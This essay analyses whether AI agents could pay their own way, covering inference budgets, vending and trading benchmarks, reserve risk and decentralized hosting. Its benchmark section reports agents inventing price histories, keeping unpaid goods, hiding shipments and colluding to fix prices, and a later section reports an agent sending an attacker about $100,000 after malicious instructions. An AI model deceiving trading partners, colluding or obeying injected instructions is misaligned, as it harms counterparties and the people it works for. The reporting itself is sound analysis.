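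Another test, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, at least reports how much text the agents produced. It gives them 122 professional tasks from 55 sub-industries. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 52 of them (42.6%) and wrote 5.1 million text tokens, apparently over the whole set. At Astra's price of $50 per million output tokens, that is $255, or about $4.90 per passed task, not counting the cost of the text it read. Claude Opus 5.5 passed one more task and wrote over four times as much. The tasks have no prices attached, so the test can't show a profit, but it shows that two agents with nearly the same score can have very different bills.

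### Running a shop and trading

Vending-Bench 2 tests whether an agent can keep a business going. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), each model gets $500, a simulated vending machine and one simulated year to make as much money as possible. The model orders stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* adds that the agent pays daily fees and must handle disruptions, and that a run uses many millions of text tokens.

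GPT-6 Astra leads Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* with an average final balance of $15,515, a gain of about $41 a day. The leaderboard doesn't list what each run's inference would cost at real prices, so the $41 isn't necessarily profit. At Astra's prices, $41 buys about 2.9 million text tokens a day if the model reads nine tokens for every one it writes. An agent that reread a long record at every step could use that many in one busy morning.

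Some of the income also came from conduct that real suppliers wouldn't tolerate for a year. Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments.

In October 2025 a company called Nof1 started a trading contest in which six leading models each got $10,000 of real money to trade crypto derivatives. By the end of the contest in early November, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max had gained about 22% and a DeepSeek model about 5%. The other four had lost between 30% and 63%, and the six accounts together had lost more than a quarter of their money. The rankings were based on account value and didn't subtract the cost of running the models. The models are now old, and two and a half weeks of trading with borrowed money is far too short to separate skill from luck. Still, the results give no reason to think an agent could rely on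 trading to pay for its server.

### A daily budget

How much an agent has to earn depends mostly on how much text it processes and which model it uses. Twenty million text tokens a day is a reasonable estimate for a busy agent. That is enough for about four tasks of 100 steps each if every step adds 1,000 tokens and the model rereads the whole record each time.

The table assumes that 18 million of these tokens are input and 2 million are output, and that the open-weight model costs an average of $0.40 per million. Digitalic's *GPT-6 Astra* lists Astra at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol at $4 and $20. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash costs $0.75 and $3.75, according to AI Central's *Convergent Evolution*. The remaining figures are assumptions, including a tenth of the inference bill for failures and retries.

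| Daily cost | Open-weight model | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Inference | $8.00 | $21.00 | $112.00 | $280.00 |
| Tools | $1.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Small server and storage | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Transaction fees | $0.10 | $0.10 | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Failures and retries | $0.80 | $2.10 | $11.20 | $28.00 |
| **Total** | **$10.40** | **$24.70** | **$124.80** | **$309.60** |

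Discounts for recently processed text would lower all four totals. However, Google's introductory price lasts only until the end of 2026, and Digitalic calls the GPT-5.6 Sol price promotional.

With the open-weight model, the agent breaks even if it completes one $200 job every 19 days. With Astra, it needs three such jobs every two days. Hosting, the part of the bill that Akash would handle, costs 50 cents a day with either model. If Akash were 80% cheaper than an ordinary server company, as its publicity has claimed, the agent would save 40 cents a day.

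### Buying text tokens or leasing a card

An agent that leases a graphics card pays the same amount however much it uses it. At $2 an hour, a data-centre card costs $48 a day, six times what the open-weight agent pays for its 20 million text tokens. Leasing becomes cheaper only above this volume:

$48 ÷ $0.40 per million = 120 million text tokens a day

The card would have to process almost 1,400 text tokens a second, day and night. Some cards can reach this rate with a small model and many requests at once, but a single agent usually waits for one answer before sending its next request. At Akash's average price for an H100, $2.73 an hour, the break-even volume rises to 164 million text tokens a day.

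The RTX 4090 has only 24 GB of memory, so it probably can't run the model that sells for $0.40 per million tokens. If it could, the card would cost $0.36 an hour, or $8.64 a day, and break even at 21.6 million text tokens a day, close to what the agent uses. A model small enough to fit would be cheaper to buy from an inference service, so the break-even volume would be higher. At $0.10 per million, it would be 86 million tokens a day.

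Leasing therefore suits only an agent with enough work to keep a card busy. Such an agent would effectively be running its own small inference service.

### How much a weaker model can earn

The $10.40 budget buys an open-weight model, and open-weight models trail the best closed ones. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the average lag at about three months on its index of general capability. On Vending-Bench 2, the open-weight GLM-5.2 ranked sixth until Andon Labs added three new closed models that scored higher in September. GLM-5.2 finished with less than 60% of Astra's balance. The Remote Labor Index leaderboard lists no open-weight models.

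Agents are improving at paid work quickly enough that a three-month delay makes a large difference. The top score on the Remote Labor Index rose about sixfold in roughly eight months, or doubled about every three months. If open-weight models followed the same path three months later, the best of them would complete about 8% of projects when the best closed model completed 16%.

The low price of open-weight models makes up for much of this on paper. At GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, a $50 budget buys about 9 million text tokens. The same number from an open-weight model at $0.40 per million costs $3.57. With an 8% success rate on $200 projects, the agent would earn an average of $16 per attempt. Even at the 2.5% success rate that the best agents managed in 2025, it would earn an average of $5, which still covers the $3.57 for inference.

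An agent with an 8% success rate delivers 11 or 12 unacceptable results for every good one, and clients would soon stop hiring a freelancer with that record. The calculation suggests that the main obstacle for an agent with a cheap model is getting and keeping clients, rather than the price of inference. To keep them, it has to succeed far more often than the formula requires.

The early successes on the Remote Labor Index were concentrated in audio editing, image generation, report writing and data retrieval. An agent that accepted only such jobs could have a much higher success rate than 8%, though other agents would probably choose the same jobs.

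### How much money to keep in reserve

Breaking even on average doesn't guarantee that an agent survives, because it has to pay its bills during bad weeks too. Let m be the average daily surplus and B the agent's balance. Let s be the standard deviation of the daily result, which measures how widely individual days vary around the average. The chance of ever running out of money is then approximately

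exp(−2mB / s²)

An agent whose daily surplus averages $1, with a standard deviation of $15, has a 41% chance of running out of money if it starts with $100 and about a 1% chance if it starts with $500.

Savings help so much because the chances of successive losses multiply. To lose $200, the agent first has to lose $100, which happens 41% of the time, and then lose another $100. The chance of both is 0.41 × 0.41, or about 17%. Doubling the daily surplus to $2 reduces the risk as much as doubling the balance.

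The formula assumes that each day's result is independent of the others, that the average and the variation never change, and that gains and losses roughly follow a normal curve. A standard deviation of $15 is also much too low for freelance income, which arrives unevenly. For example, an agent that pays $10.40 every day and receives $200 about once every 17 or 18 days still has an average surplus of $1 a day, but its standard deviation is about $46.

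| Starting balance | Steady income (s = $15) | Occasional $200 jobs (s = $46) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| $100 | 41% | 91% |
| $500 | 1% | 62% |
| $5,000 | almost 0% | 1% |

Both agents satisfy the condition of Qu and colleagues. An agent whose revenue exactly equals its costs satisfies it too, but the formula gives that agent a 100% chance of eventually running out of funds, whatever its starting balance. A self-funding agent therefore needs a surplus as well as a reserve, and someone has to supply the reserve before the agent has earned anything.

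Sudden losses are another problem. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, describe an agent called Lobstar Wilde that meant to tip someone $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. Another agent, AIxbt, sent an attacker about $100,000 after receiving malicious instructions. An agent can also suddenly lose its source of income, for example if a website bans it. Its average surplus then turns negative, and its reserve only determines how long it can keep running, which is 48 days for a $500 reserve at $10.40 a day.

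Holding the reserve in a volatile crypto token adds to the risk. AKT's 12.1% fall in a single week would have cost an agent with $500 in AKT about $60, or two months of surplus at $1 a day. If a token's price typically moves by 5% a day, a $500 balance varies by $25 a day. Combined with the $15 daily variation from the agent's work, this gives a standard deviation of √(15² + 25²), or about $29 a day, and raises the risk of running out of money from 1% to roughly 30%. This estimate is rough because the swings get smaller in dollars as the balance shrinks, and it leaves out the possibility that clients who pay in the same token spend less when its price falls.

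A stablecoin avoids most of this, but its holder depends on the issuer. Akash's ACT credits also keep their dollar value, but they can be spent only on machines on Akash.

### Whether cheaper inference helps

Qu and colleagues argue that falling costs will let agents do more kinds of work at a profit. They mention MiniMax M2.5, a model that its developer says costs about a dollar an hour to run. But every other agent can rent the same models at the same prices.

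Suppose several agents each spend $4 per attempt at a job and succeed half the time, so each completed job costs them $8 on average. If they compete only on price, they will bid the price down to a little over $8. If inference then becomes half as expensive, their cost per completed job drops to $4 and competition lowers the price to a little over that, so clients get most of the savings. An agent can keep a larger margin only if it has an advantage over its rivals, such as a higher success rate or clients who trust it.

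Self-funding agents also have to compete with Level 1 agents. Neither a sponsored agent nor a human freelancer who uses AI has to cover costs from each day's sales. The agent can work at a loss for as long as its sponsor likes, and the freelancer may charge very little for the AI's part of the work.

Andon Labs has tried this on a small scale by putting three agents' vending machines at the same location. Their average balances were lower than when each ran a machine alone:

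| Model | Alone | With two rivals | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

All three still made money, so competition reduced their margins without eliminating them. But there were only four games, and an open marketplace, where anyone can start another copy, would have far more than three sellers.

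Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that agents in an earlier contest tried to protect their margins by fixing prices. According to Libero's *Cosa succede se l'IA prende il controllo di un'attività commerciale?*, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell a bottle of water that cost $1.50 for less than $2.15. It then charged $2.14, and Claude Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Buyers will switch between identical goods to save one cent, and many outputs of the same open-weight model are nearly identical.

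SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) summarizes a working paper by Siddiq and Zhang of UCLA, who followed 49,610 freelancers across 2.26 million contracts on the freelance marketplace Upwork between 2021 and early 2026. In the work most exposed to language models, demand fell by about 7% after ChatGPT appeared. Education, job history and client ratings became worse predictors of who got hired, and the posted hourly rate became a better one. This could help an agent with no job history find its first client, but it would also force the agent to compete mainly on price.

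Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) reports that Upwork saw AI reduce activity on contracts of $500 or less, a range that includes the typical $200 project. In the first quarter of 2026, the number of contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90% from a year earlier, while average income per contract fell by 13%. These figures imply that clients spent about 65% more in total on this work, as lower prices attracted more buyers.

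*Work at the Frontier*, a study by OpenAI with Upwork, is more encouraging: it reports that AI-related projects have larger budgets and more hours. Both companies have an interest in that conclusion, but it may well be true. Clients can budget more for complicated AI projects even as simple ones get cheaper. However, Huxiu reports that nearly half of AI-related IT projects ask for expert-level experience, so an unknown agent is often least likely to win the projects with larger budgets.

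Cheaper inference would still let an agent run longer without income. If the open-weight agent's inference bill halved, its total daily costs would fall from $10.40 to $6.00, and a $500 reserve would last 83 days instead of 48. An agent that earns irregularly, or whose supporters would pay it anyway, could keep that saving, but one that sells the same work as everybody else probably couldn't keep it for long.

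### "Near-term possibility" or mere automation?

Qu and colleagues call self-sovereign agents, which could fund, copy and adapt themselves, "a near-term possibility". Level 2 is much easier to reach, and they make a reasonable case that an agent could reach it. An agent could specialize in one profitable task and do almost nothing between jobs, so it wouldn't have to make money continuously or at every kind of work. In the budget above, an agent that paused its inference and tools would pay about 50 cents a day for its server, so $100 would keep it available for more than six months.

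Qu and colleagues offer weaker evidence of actual earnings. They cite the Remote Labor Index as showing agents completing freelance projects on Upwork, but the agents only repeated work that humans had already sold, and no client paid them. They also cite a developer's LinkedIn post about an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That is about $29 a day, enough to pay for the open-weight agent in the table. But it is only about ten cents per post, and the platform could stop paying at any time. Qu and colleagues acknowledge little evidence of agents supporting themselves over long periods.

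Allen and colleagues object to a different claim, that a crypto wallet makes an agent autonomous. In their terms, an agent has "intelligence autonomy" if it can act on its own perception and learning, and many agents already have a good deal of it. An agent has "execution autonomy" if others can't easily tamper with it, censor it or shut it down. They argue that a wallet provides neither, because letting an agent pay without a human approving each transaction is just automation, and programs can already make automatic payments through ordinary financial companies.

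The two papers agree more than their wording suggests. Qu and colleagues accept that a Level 2 agent still depends on its host, so it can fund itself without being independent. Neither paper supports treating a wallet, or even a year of profits, as proof of independence.

*The Agent Economy* argues that agents can't rely on centralized cloud companies because these require human payment methods. It proposes that agents use the crypto they earn to rent machines from independent owners, in a closed loop without human money. The premise fails if even one centralized company accepts stablecoins and asks for no documents. An agent can then pay that company with USDC earned from its clients, which keeps the loop closed without a decentralized market.

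Cost isn't a strong argument for decentralization either. Allen and colleagues think small jobs such as inference are likely to be cheaper on decentralized networks, but they say there is too little data to predict when. For the agent in the budget, even free hosting would save only 50 cents a day.

The best reply is that in a market, the agent can switch to another seller if one refuses to serve it. A company that accepts stablecoins can change its terms, and a customer who has prepaid may lose both the service and the balance. On Akash, a buyer can hold another auction in the same format and pay from the same wallet. Allen and colleagues note that a blockchain can process an agent's transaction exactly like a person's, which matters if companies begin to refuse payments from agents.

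Several ordinary companies can also provide substitutes. If three sellers each had a 5% chance of refusing the agent in a given month, and decided independently, the chance that all three would refuse would be one in 8,000. The benefit comes from having sellers who decide separately, whether or not they belong to a token network. Akash's advantage is that the agent can use new providers as they join, without learning a new ordering system or accepting another company's terms. That advantage is greater for servers than for model outputs, because an agent that relies on a particular closed model has no substitute for that model's developer.

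Having many sellers would help much less if they all refused for the same reason, such as a new law or a sanctions list. Machine owners in different countries would be less likely to act together than three companies in one country. But the agent's money may still depend on a few firms. Marino and Juels identify exchanges, companies that hold customers' keys, and stablecoin issuers as places where someone can still block or freeze funds. If Circle froze the agent's USDC, the agent couldn't exchange it for AKT or use it to pay any of Akash's providers.
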